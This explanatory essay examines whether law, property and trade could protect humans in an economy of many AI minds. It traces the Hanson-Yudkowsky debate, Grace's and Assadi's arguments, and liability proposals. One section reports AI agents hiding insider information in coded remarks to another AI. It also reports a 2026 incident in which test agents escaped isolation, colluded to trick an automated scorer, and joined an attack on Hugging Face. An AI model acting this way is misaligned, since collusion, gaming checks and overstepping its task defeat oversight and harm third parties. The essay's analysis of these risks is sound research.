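# Law, Property and Trade as Safeguards in an Economy of Many Machine Minds

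## The 2008 debate and the argument in outline

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live peacefully alongside far more capable machine minds, even if those minds did not share human values. Law, contract and property already keep order among people who want different things, and Hanson saw no reason for them to stop working once some of the parties are machines. His one condition was that machine intelligence develop across the whole economy, so that no single machine or project becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the design of safe artificial intelligence (AI), expected this condition to fail and thought humans would lose their place in the legal system even if it held.

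### The debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They exchanged their first posts in June 2008 and wrote almost daily from mid-November to mid-December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 29 June 2011 they debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, many of the comments and a transcript of the live debate.

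Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years in computer research. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the book. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that few events in history would compare with it, and that somebody should be working on making it safe.

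Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly about how the first machine minds would be made. Hanson expected them to be *ems*, his word (at first he said "bots") for brain emulations, which are software that copies the working of a particular human brain and can do that person's work. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that programmers would write an artificial mind directly.

They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. In a *local takeover*, one initially small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The debaters called the growth that leads to it "foom". In a *distributed takeoff*, machine intelligence improves across many firms and countries that buy, sell and copy from one another, and no project pulls far ahead. Hanson gave a chance of under 1 percent that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly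 powerful, and understood Yudkowsky to give over 10 percent. They did not disagree about speed itself. Hanson guessed that the world economy, which then doubled about every sixteen years, might come to double in a week to a month, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together.

Hanson drew on growth economics and on cases such as that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before most people, and his 1968 demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing amazed the profession. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few deep insights rarely carry one team far, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from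 many places and leak from one team to another. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse to an AI that redesigns itself. He thought the right comparisons were the first molecule that copied itself and the arrival of the human brain, and that growth economics, which was based only on human beings, was a poor guide to minds built differently.

The audience at Jane Street voted on whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would control a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and most of the supporters they lost had become undecided.

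The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A local takeover would give one AI the option of becoming a singleton, but a singleton could also arise in other ways. Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military as an example. He wanted some kind of singleton because he feared that without one, rival powers would squander most of the universe's resources on seizing and defending them, and nobody could stop the owner of a remote computer from torturing the minds inside it. Hanson did not rule out that a well-chosen singleton might be desirable, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

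*Alignment* means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity want. The term came into use after the debate, in which Yudkowsky wrote of "Friendly AI". Hanson thought that phrase could refer either to whether the winners of a race to build machine minds would treat the losers decently or to whether the machines would cooperate with the people who made them. When he asked which of these was the worry, Yudkowsky chose the second without hesitation. Hanson thought developers already had fairly strong reasons to avoid building creatures that would rebel, and that the danger came from developers who overestimated their control.

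### Hanson's argument

Hanson never set out his case for law and property as a list. It lies scattered through a few posts and comments, most fully in "Wrapping Up", his post of 7 December 2008. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Machine minds arrive gradually and in many hands.
2. They enter existing systems of law, contract and property.
3. Those systems keep the peace among parties with different values.
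4. Humans own assets when this begins.

So if machine minds come to want different things than humans do, humans lose roughly as much from that difference as each generation already loses when the next one replaces it.

"When one AI's values would decide the outcome" covers premise 1, and "Making AI agents answerable to law" covers premise 2. "How law can protect people weaker than those who enforce it" and "When trade pays better than seizure" cover premise 3, and "Living on property when machines do the work" covers premise 4. "Value change as generational change" covers the conclusion, and "Losing influence while the law still holds" covers what could go wrong for humans even if all four premises are true.

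To illustrate a gradual arrival in many hands, Hanson described how an em industry might start. Once one project had a working emulation, investors would put large sums into its rivals, and he did not expect the leader to stay much more than a year ahead. Making ems cheap would then take many small cost savings, and the first team to build an em might not be the first to sell one at a profit. The leader could earn trillions without being able to take over the world. Projects afraid of losing could also buy shares in one another. Hanson compared this to the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers to the powers of the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country making the threat.

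The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky contains two accounts of how machines come under the law, one for ems and one for other AIs. An em would run on rented or borrowed hardware, and people would authorise a new copy of themselves only if they expected that copy to have a life worth living. For other AIs, Hanson expected developers to secure cooperation by controlling the machine directly, by giving it a stake in property and contract, or by building it with cooperative values. He compared such machines to pit bulls, which he thought people should be free to raise if they can pay for the harm the dogs might do to the neighbours. Developers would show that they could pay, perhaps by carrying insurance, and worried insurers would test the machines and slow their development where necessary.

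Hanson left the legal status of ems open. Depending on local politics, they might be illegal, enslaved, free but subject to eviction if they fell behind on rent, or free but in debt. He preferred free ems, but held that his economic forecasts did not depend much on their legal status. His argument that ems would leave humans alone seems to depend on it more, because his main reason is that ems need the law to protect them from each other, and enslaved ems with no rights would have little of that protection to lose.

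That reason is central to premise 3. Hanson wrote that evolved bonds of family and group do little to explain cooperation among millions of strangers. He argued that people cooperate because they dislike risk, because their values conflict mainly over resources, which fighting destroys, and because they have the intelligence and institutions to enforce deals that benefit both sides. Ems and AIs would be in the same position toward one another, so they too would want courts and secure property, and exterminating the human owners would endanger those institutions. On this account, humans need the machines to value peace among themselves and to be unable to betray one class of owners without endangering that peace, but they don't need the machines' affection or the strength to resist them.

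Hanson expected limited rights, such as title to land, to survive, and thought a tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy would be plenty to live on. He did not expect the original owners to draw most of the future's income forever, because he doubted that anyone would enforce such a lopsided system.

Humans would give up their say in what the world is for. *Value drift* is the gradual change, from one generation or design to the next, in what a society's dominant minds care about. Hanson expected it to continue as it always had. His example was an em that minds death only mildly because other recent copies of it are still alive, and he did not find that prospect terrible. He later made an explicit comparison with human generations, in which the old save for a comfortable retirement but still lose control of the world to the young. This comparison goes beyond the four premises, which imply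 that humans would have peace and an income. How much humans should mind what everybody else does with the rest is a separate question.

Hanson accepted that everything changes if premise 1 is false. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if one AI could outgrow the world, and nobody could stop others from trying to build it, the only reasonable course would be to try to be first, with an AI whose wants its makers had chosen carefully and understood. He even said he might join such an effort.

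### Yudkowsky's opposing picture

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's views several times, and Yudkowsky rejected the summaries. In "What Core Argument?" Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky's argument required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He pictured it taking some years to bring an AI to a critical point, after which the AI would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and then grow further. The next day, 11 December, he reluctantly published a bare list of his positions.

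According to that list, an AI that reaches a certain point in its development can improve itself strongly and repeatedly, until its abilities approach the limits of its hardware. The rise would probably look fast to a human, but Yudkowsky said that his core argument would hold just as well if it took two years. By default, researchers with shallow insight build the AI, which alters itself haphazardly and may shift its values in the process. Eventually it becomes capable enough to guarantee that later changes will not alter its values, which then stay fixed permanently. Yudkowsky used "value drift" for this shifting inside a single machine, which is narrower than the drift of a whole society that Hanson had in mind.

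He argued that an AI with such values and a decisive lead would gain far more by taking everything than by trading. So he wanted the first AI with such a lead to be a Friendly one, able to rewrite itself a billion times without altering its goals. It should work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and adopt that, and he insisted that its programmers should not write their own ideals into it. He also rejected Hanson's suggestion that building it amounted to making war on the rest of the world.

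All of that concerns a local takeover, but Yudkowsky also had an objection to premise 3 that applies to a distributed takeoff. In a comment on "Wrapping Up", he told Hanson that Hanson had skipped the weak point in his own case. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If they do, and if nothing in them treasures human life, they could trivially coordinate to cut "statue-slow, defenseless" humans out of the system, and every AI would profit. He added that human economies run partly on an evolved sense of honour, which machines might lack, and that without it people would have to spend vastly more on policing each other.

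Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. Genuinely selfish creatures can cooperate on a large scale if they have the right institutions, though they need somewhat more policing. AIs would need to preserve those institutions, and he thought that coordinating to exterminate humans while doing so would be far from easy. He also asked why an AI would be purely selfish just because nobody had specially designed it to be friendly.

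The point about selfish creatures does not answer the objection. In his next reply in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky explained that his remark about honour concerned selfish beings with human attention spans. An AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so he expected AIs to cooperate very well and feared that they would do so without humans. Hanson's case therefore rests on his other claim, that the machines could not strip one class of owners of its rights without weakening everybody's. Neither man offered evidence about that claim in 2008, and they did not discuss it in their live debate in 2011, except that Yudkowsky said in his summing up that even without a local takeover, people would be left behind if nobody could upgrade their biological brains.

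## How law can protect people weaker than those who enforce it

Hanson claimed in 2008 that machines could not strip one class of owners of its rights without weakening everybody's, but he said little about why. The claim needs explaining because law usually protects weak people by putting somebody stronger on their side. If machines come to do nearly all the work and hold nearly all the force, they will also run the courts and the police, and humans will have nobody stronger to call on. Hanson and several others, some of them critics, later tried to work out whether the machines would protect human owners anyway.

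### Choosing robots like a country to live in

In 2009 Hanson asked the students in his law and economics class what kind of future robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived, easy to kill and without values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time mostly accepted that robots might be very capable, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

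Hanson compared the choice to emigration. People who had to leave their country would look for a place where they already knew and liked somebody, employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap, and their lives and property were safe. They would be unlikely to choose it by how its inhabitants answered a survey about values. People choosing a country to retire in would look for much the same things, but would care less about the demand for their skills. Hanson thought humans would be like emigrants until robots became vastly more capable than they were, and like retirees after that. As retirees, their savings would buy them "a comfortable if not central place", provided that the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

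Hanson acknowledged that some values of immigrants do matter. In a democracy, a large number of newcomers might vote to overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. Both worries apply to robots too. Another weakness of the comparison with retirement is that foreign pensioners live among people who have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas robots may never grow old.

In 2010 Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that a powerful AI need not be hostile to be disastrous. If it valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson answered that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the reasons people have always had for fearing foreigners, and he listed three:

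- **Fear of strangers.** Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them. Trade, contract, law and treaties have since made peace possible between people who differ. Each side needs to know what behaviour to expect of the other and to speak a language that the other can translate, but they need not share values.
- **Fear of being outbid.** Richer newcomers may buy up scarce goods such as houses with a sea view, a problem that belongs with "Living on property when machines do the work".
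- **War and theft.** Hanson admitted that nobody can guarantee that these will go on declining. He thought people had reduced them mainly by learning to make binding commitments and to monitor the acts that matter most, and that empathy with distant strangers had played little part.

Readers took him to mean that robots were harmless, so he added a note with two recommendations. The first was to mix humans and robots so thoroughly that natural alliances include both, which would make the distinction between them less conspicuous than other distinctions. The second was to have one set of institutions that keeps the peace among humans, among robots and between the two, and that treats them as alike as possible. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he later called strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts the most promising way to soften the conflict. Such contracts would let an older generation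 save for its later years and cheaply pay the young to keep up old loyalties.

By 2017 Hanson had also drawn a comparison with firms, cities and nations, most of which are already more powerful than most individuals and, in his view, smarter. Outsiders keep them in check without approving their actions in advance or knowing their motives in detail. People harmed by an organisation can sue it, its owners and its managers, or stop dealing with it. Bystanders can punish it informally and earn their associates' approval for doing so. Political coalitions can shut it out and turn governments against it. Hanson acknowledged that these methods sometimes fail and that the failures include wars and revolutions, but he saw no reason why they should stop working on organisations that use AI.

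This comparison is weaker than it seems, because every firm and state that people have so far kept in check was made up of people. Its staff had families and consciences, and so did the judges and customers who restrained it. To know whether law would still protect humans among organisations without humans, we need to know which parts of that restraint depend on human nature and which would work among any creatures able to plan ahead.

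### How a coalition of enforcers holds together

The researcher Katja Grace tried to separate the two. She had first thought Hanson's idea unlikely and changed her mind somewhat as she worked through it. She began with the calculation that seems to doom humans. A powerful creature would take a person's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the person might produce with it. Once machines can replace a worker immediately and cheaply, every human fails that test. Grace noticed that this describes one powerful AI dealing with one person, and that it need not hold for many of each. When there are many, law changes the calculation, in four steps:

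1. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, even if no single agent is stronger than all the others together. The fighting costs the group more than peace would, but whoever is strongest at the moment profits, so it continues.
2. Law ends this when the members of a very large group commit themselves in advance to side with whoever comes under attack. Anyone who tries to dominate a weaker party then faces the whole group.
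3. To rob a minority in spite of this, plotters need a majority of the group, measured by power, to change sides at the same moment. They have to recruit that majority before they have won. Anyone they approach may report them, and has good reason to, since the group may also punish people who knew and kept quiet. Each new member makes the plot easier to discover and more alarming to everyone else.
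4. If the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has just shown that it will plunder a minority. All of them now expect the others to join in next time, so the next seizure is easier to organise. Many of those who could have joined the first one should therefore expect a real chance of being among the next victims.

These steps do not depend on the victims' own strength. Humans could be entirely powerless and still be safe, as long as there are many powerful enforcers who cannot easily combine against the law. Their safety depends on how power is spread among the enforcers. If three enforcers together were as powerful as the rest of the world, they could arrange a takeover far more easily than millions could.

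Grace thought that neither the risk of exposure nor the fear of being next depends on anything unique to humans. Two other supports of law might depend on human traits, and one of them is empathy. Most people would probably refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely and return to normal life afterwards. Kindness could therefore explain why nobody robs the elderly or the left-handed just as well as law could, so their safety is poor evidence for the power of law. Grace expected creatures without empathy to find it a little easier to organise a seizure, but did not think that empathy accounted for much of the stability.

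Conformity helps preserve whatever arrangement exists, because people copy their neighbours, but it also makes the rest follow faster once enough people have changed sides. Grace could not say whether advanced machines would be more or less conformist than people. If they are good judges, they have more reason to copy one another.

### What joining a seizure would be worth

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs could seize the human share at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each of them already holds. An AI that owned *w* before the seizure would then own *w*/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that the precedent adds a probability *p* that this AI will later lose everything itself. If the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average outcome, it gains from the seizure when

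(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *h*) > *w*,

which simplifies to *p* < *h*. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, the seizure makes each AI about 1 percent richer, and joining pays only if it adds less than 1 percent to the AI's own risk of ruin. If humans own 30 percent, each AI becomes about 43 percent richer, and joining pays at any added risk below 30 percent. Hanson's expectation that humans would end up with a tiny fraction of a vast economy therefore counts in their favour here. The temptation is greatest if machines become able to seize human property while humans still own much of the world.

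The example leaves out the damage a seizure would do. Suppose fighting, or a loss of confidence among investors, destroys a fraction *d* of everyone's remaining wealth. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *h*. When humans own 1 percent, destroying 1 percent of wealth cancels the gain, even for an AI that has no fear of being next. When humans own 30 percent and the seizure destroys 10 percent, an AI still gains on average by joining if the added risk is below about 22 percent. An AI that dislikes risk would join only if the added risk were lower than that.

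The example may also understate the appeal of seizure, because AIs might put human land and computers to much better use than humans do, and ringleaders might take more than their proportional share. It also ignores the punishment for a failed plot. Most importantly, it treats *p* as known, although Hanson and his critics disagree mainly about how large *p* is.

### The objection that machines would exclude humans together

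Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that AIs able to read source code would have no trouble "coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems", which amounts to saying that *p* would be close to zero. That ability would undo both of the safeguards that Grace thought any agents would share. Recruiting for a plot is dangerous because the recruit may be an informer, but an AI that can read the recruit's code would know beforehand whether it was going to inform. A first seizure is frightening because nobody can be sure it will be the last, but AIs that can read each other's code could prove that humans would be the only victims. With *p* at zero and no damage, taking even 1 percent of the world's wealth is worth the trouble. AIs loyal to the law could use the same ability to find plotters, so its overall effect is to make it easier to establish whatever arrangement most of the AIs would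 prefer if they could trust each other. Purely self-interested AIs might well prefer one without human owners.

Grace had her own worry, which doesn't depend on minds being readable. The line between humans and machines is an obvious *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If every AI expects the others to side with the machines, they can act together with little plotting for an informer to report. An obvious line also weakens the fear of being robbed next. When no other division in society is as clear, robbing everyone on the other side of this one can look like a special case that would naturally go no further. Grace therefore hoped for a great variety of machines and of mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendship across the line. She thought it would be terrible to give the two groups different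 laws from the start. Existing law already does so to some extent, since corporations can own property and sue in their own names while AI systems generally cannot.

Yudkowsky had raised the point about source code in a comment on Hanson's post "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" of 9 December 2008. Hanson's reply discussed only how fast AIs could improve themselves, not coordination. In the post, he had already granted that AIs might open their minds to inspection to show that their promises were sincere. He doubted that this would settle the matter, because self-deception might shift to the process that produced their beliefs. He suggested that AIs might need to provide audit trails for that process too.

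An exchange under another of Hanson's posts that day exposed a difficulty in his position. Hanson did not expect AIs to enforce a system that gave most income to a few ancient owners, so Yudkowsky asked him what exactly a poor majority of AIs would be thinking as they replaced it, and how they would do so. Hanson said only that he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. The question matters because AIs that can agree to cancel the claims of a few rich ancients, while keeping everybody else's, can also seize property selectively. In the illustration above, they have less reason to bother with small holdings, but they are no less able to take them.

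Hanson gave a fuller answer in 2023 in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for the magazine Quillette. He conceded that coalitions have sometimes risen up and taken other people's assets, in what he called "grabby" revolutions, and that this could happen again with or without AI. Any coalition that thinks it has enough force, even temporarily, might try one. He pointed out that working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their savings. Economists, he wrote, think this hardly ever happens more because of fear than because of morality. People fear legal punishment and the disapproval of others, and those who might start a first revolution also have to fear that it would make later ones easier, with themselves as the targets. This last fear is Grace's fourth step again, and Hanson did not explain why machines would see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves. His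 two recommendations of 2010 come closer to an answer, because a society that had followed them would have no obvious line between humans and machines for a coalition to act on. But they are advice about what to build, and they offer no protection if people build something else.

### Why a machine might fear being next

Guive Assadi tries to fill this gap in *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026. He proposes letting AIs own property and earn wages, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. He does not assume that humans would still have useful work to do. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI progress.

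Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all of it, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure on that scale would destroy everyone's trust in property.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan (2026) objected that an Alaskan is in much the same position as any other American, whereas humans who produce nothing would be in a very different position from AIs that do all the work. The AIs could therefore cut off everyone who contributes nothing and still feel perfectly safe, because they themselves would be useful.

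Assadi replied that the useful AIs would not stay useful. He imagined three grades of machine, each more capable than the last. The weakest grade still has work when humans have none, but better models will make it obsolete too, and it will then live on its savings as the humans do. A rule that owners who no longer work may lose everything threatens anyone who expects to stop working. Machines therefore have a stake in keeping retirement secure even if they do not age, which restores part of Hanson's comparison with retirees. This argument only works if machines keep improving after they have overtaken humans, and if the old ones cannot simply upgrade themselves. Filan found continued progress plausible, but he thought designers could make AIs much easier to upgrade than human brains. Assadi asked why humans, or at least digital copies of them, could not have upgrades as well.

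Filan then supposed that one kind of AI had reached the limit of what is possible and would never be obsolete. It does 60 percent of all work, lesser AIs do the other 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi answered that the lesser AIs would see what happened to the humans and refuse to work for the same wages, which could cost the leading AIs more than the human property was worth. Filan pointed out that the leading AIs might instead destroy the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which has no equivalent for a human conqueror who captures land. Assadi thought that the lesser AIs could threaten to wreck their own hardware first. Both considered it an open question how hard computers would be to break in such a world.

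Assadi has a better answer than Hanson had in 2008 to Yudkowsky's central point, that machines can read each other's minds. Today's AIs are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, and the resulting code is opaque even to the AI that runs on it. Assadi notes that fully rational parties can still fail to agree, because they hide information from one another or cannot bind their future selves. He also considers an AI that rivals design together to enforce a treaty. One party might plant a hidden weakness in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to check the design. Filan replied that humans can at least record an AI's training data and look at all of its artificial neurons, which nobody can do with a person. Assadi agreed that researchers understand these networks better than neuroscientists understand the brain. His answer therefore depends on the networks being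 opaque, which may not last, and many researchers are working to make them easier to understand.

Assadi again drew a comparison with organisations, noting that Amazon leaves the property of an ice-cream seller on a beach alone, even though the seller has none of its lawyers or software. Filan thought this showed that few differences in the ability to coordinate exclude the weaker party, but could not show that none do. Language was a difference that excluded other animals, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every important method of coordination. He suggested that accurate simulations of other agents might be the next one.

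### What history shows

Assadi also appeals to history the most, in short accounts chosen to support his proposal. He relies heavily on War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of nationalising industry without compensation, requisitioning crops and abolishing private trade between 1918 and 1921. In the interview with Filan, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. He acknowledges in his essay that the First World War and the Russian Civil War did some of the damage. Even without that complication, the episode is the wrong test because the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Grace fear a seizure limited to a clearly defined group that leaves all other owners secure.

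The removal of the Cherokees is a closer match. They were a distinct people with their own land and treaties with the federal government, and many had taken up the modern farming that earlier American policy encouraged. President Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless took their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the decision also harmed Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse.

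Those harms are real, but his theory predicts a different one. If seizing one group's property makes every owner feel less safe, white Americans should have feared for their own titles, and Assadi gives no evidence that they did. The distinction between settlers and Indians seems to have worked the way Grace feared the distinction between humans and machines might.

Assadi thinks that Tasmania is the clearest case in which conquerors gained by taking everything. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and they had gradually lost most of their technology. The British found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many of the islanders in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they died out. He contrasts this with India, where the British conquered a society much more like their own and let some royal houses keep their lands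 until 1948. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs, and in less danger if many kinds of AI grew up inside organisations that also employ people. That supports Hanson's advice to mix the groups, although a few conquests are weak evidence for a rule about machines.

The fear of being next has also failed to protect people when it was justified. Assadi cites Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime only when it persecuted Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. The persecution did spread, as Grace's fourth step predicts, but people who might have foreseen this did not act in time. Machines might be better at looking ahead, but they would also need to believe that if one group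 lost its protection, others would lose theirs.

Grace thought the most informative cases would be groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead, because law has to protect them without much help from empathy. Her impression was that these groups usually do much better than they would without law, even though others often steal from them under the guise of justice. She said she had not looked into this extensively.

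Assadi also draws a lesson from slave revolts, which have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the ruler of newly independent Haiti, ordered the killing of all the French who remained there. Assadi argues that if humans deny AIs any rights, they themselves create the division between the two groups and give every AI a reason to side with the other AIs. Hanson agrees in the Quillette essay that enslaving AIs who might resent it would be dangerous. He adds that freeing them would cost little, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them.

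### What AI agents have done together

Some evidence now comes from AI systems acting together. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI gave investment advice while holding unfavourable inside information about Microsoft. It was told not to reveal this information but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about buying Microsoft shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers did not understand the remark, but a second AI did and based its investment decision on it. AIs can therefore conspire in plain view of people. However, Grace's mechanism relies on other AIs to expose a plot, and the second AI was able to understand the hidden message.

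A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks that they were meant to do in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so that they could trick it.

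The organisers recruited quickly on a message board that every participant could read, although recruiting should be the dangerous moment for a conspiracy. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and they were generally inclined to help peers. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Coordination was far from perfect, and Wijk and colleagues also describe conflicts among the agents.

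The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more long transcripts than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

The incident is a reason to be less confident that AIs will be too wary of one another to break rules together. It is weaker evidence about a society of machines with different owners and aims. Almost all of these agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and they shared the goal of passing the same test. They also had no property to fear losing, so the precedent that Hanson, Grace and Assadi rely on did not apply to them. Agents from rival firms, each with its own assets at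 stake, would be a fairer test.

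## Making AI agents answerable to law

The machines in Hanson's argument have reason to protect property because they live under the same law as everybody else. In 2008 he said little about what putting machines under that law would require. Law can restrain someone only if a court can identify who is responsible, there is a fair chance that somebody will notice the offence, and the responsible party has something to lose. Most adult humans meet these conditions because each has one body, a name and usually some savings. An *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may have none of these.

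### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968. He treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. In its simplest form, his condition is that a penalty deters an offence when

*q* × *L* > *g*,

where *q* is the probability of punishment, *L* is what the offender loses if punished, and *g* is the gain from the offence. Suppose an offence brings in $100,000 and the authorities punish one offender in ten. The fine must then exceed $1 million. If they punish half of all offenders, any fine above $200,000 will do. A government can therefore make up for poor detection with heavier fines, which cost it less than more police.

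This works only up to the limit of the offender's wealth. Someone who owns $300,000 cannot lose more than that, so with a one-in-ten chance of punishment the expected loss is at most $30,000, however large a fine the judge sets. To deter this person, the authorities would have to punish more than one offender in three. Fines cannot deter an agent that owns nothing, even if every offence is detected.

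Courts send people to prison when they cannot pay, and the nearest equivalent for an AI is to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this threat may add little deterrence. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it anyway, and an AI that can plan ahead will expect this. If an agent values its continued operation at 100 units but is 90 percent sure that its owner will soon replace it, the threat of shutdown puts only 10 units at stake. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 5 units.

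Copying causes a different problem, because punishment deters only if the agent making the decision cares about it. A copy may finish its work and stop running before anyone investigates, so that the penalty falls on later copies it doesn't care about. Or the copies may all care about one goal and hardly at all about their own survival. Deleting the culprit then sets that goal back only by the effort of starting another copy. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack put the group ahead of their own success. An em like Hanson's minds death only mildly, so the death penalty would barely deter it. A court could order every copy deleted, but that would punish many that had done nothing wrong, along with the people who depend on them.

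Rich defendants can also escape deterrence if the harm is large enough. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay what a court orders, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such defendants tend to take too little care. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average. But the developer can never lose more than its $10 billion, so the precaution would save it only $50 million on average, and it will not pay for it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay on AI liability, gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

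Proposals for bringing AIs under the law roughly follow the three routes to cooperation that Hanson named in 2008: control, property and built-in values.

### Holding the owner or developer liable

The most familiar approach holds the company that built or ran the AI liable, rather than the AI itself. Hanson proposed a version of this in *Foom Liability* (2023). He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if a local takeover was likely and impose little burden if it was not. For every AI that escapes its owners and overpowers everyone, he expected many near misses, in which an AI tries to hide its plans and fails, or breaks free but is too weak to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more heavily for closer ones, their efforts to avoid them would also make the worst case less likely.

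Hanson would make owners pay even if they had been careful, a rule known as strict liability. Courts already apply it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. He would also require anyone at substantial risk of such a claim to carry insurance. The damages *D* would follow the formula

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero, *F* is a multiplier above one, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

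- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Hanson did not specify values for *M* and *F*. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, an AI that does $2 million of damage with three of these signs present costs its owner (1 + 2) × 2³, or $24 million. With all eight signs, the same damage costs $768 million. Because *M* is above zero, an incident that harms almost no one can still be expensive.

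Yudkowsky commented that he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Another writer, in a LessWrong reply also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took the idea for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred it to a ban or a pause. The writer suggested requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Whoever carried the liability would then have good reason to study the risks. However, the $1 billion precaution in the earlier example would save an insurer providing $100 billion of cover only $500 million on average. It would pay for itself only if the cover exceeded $200 billion.

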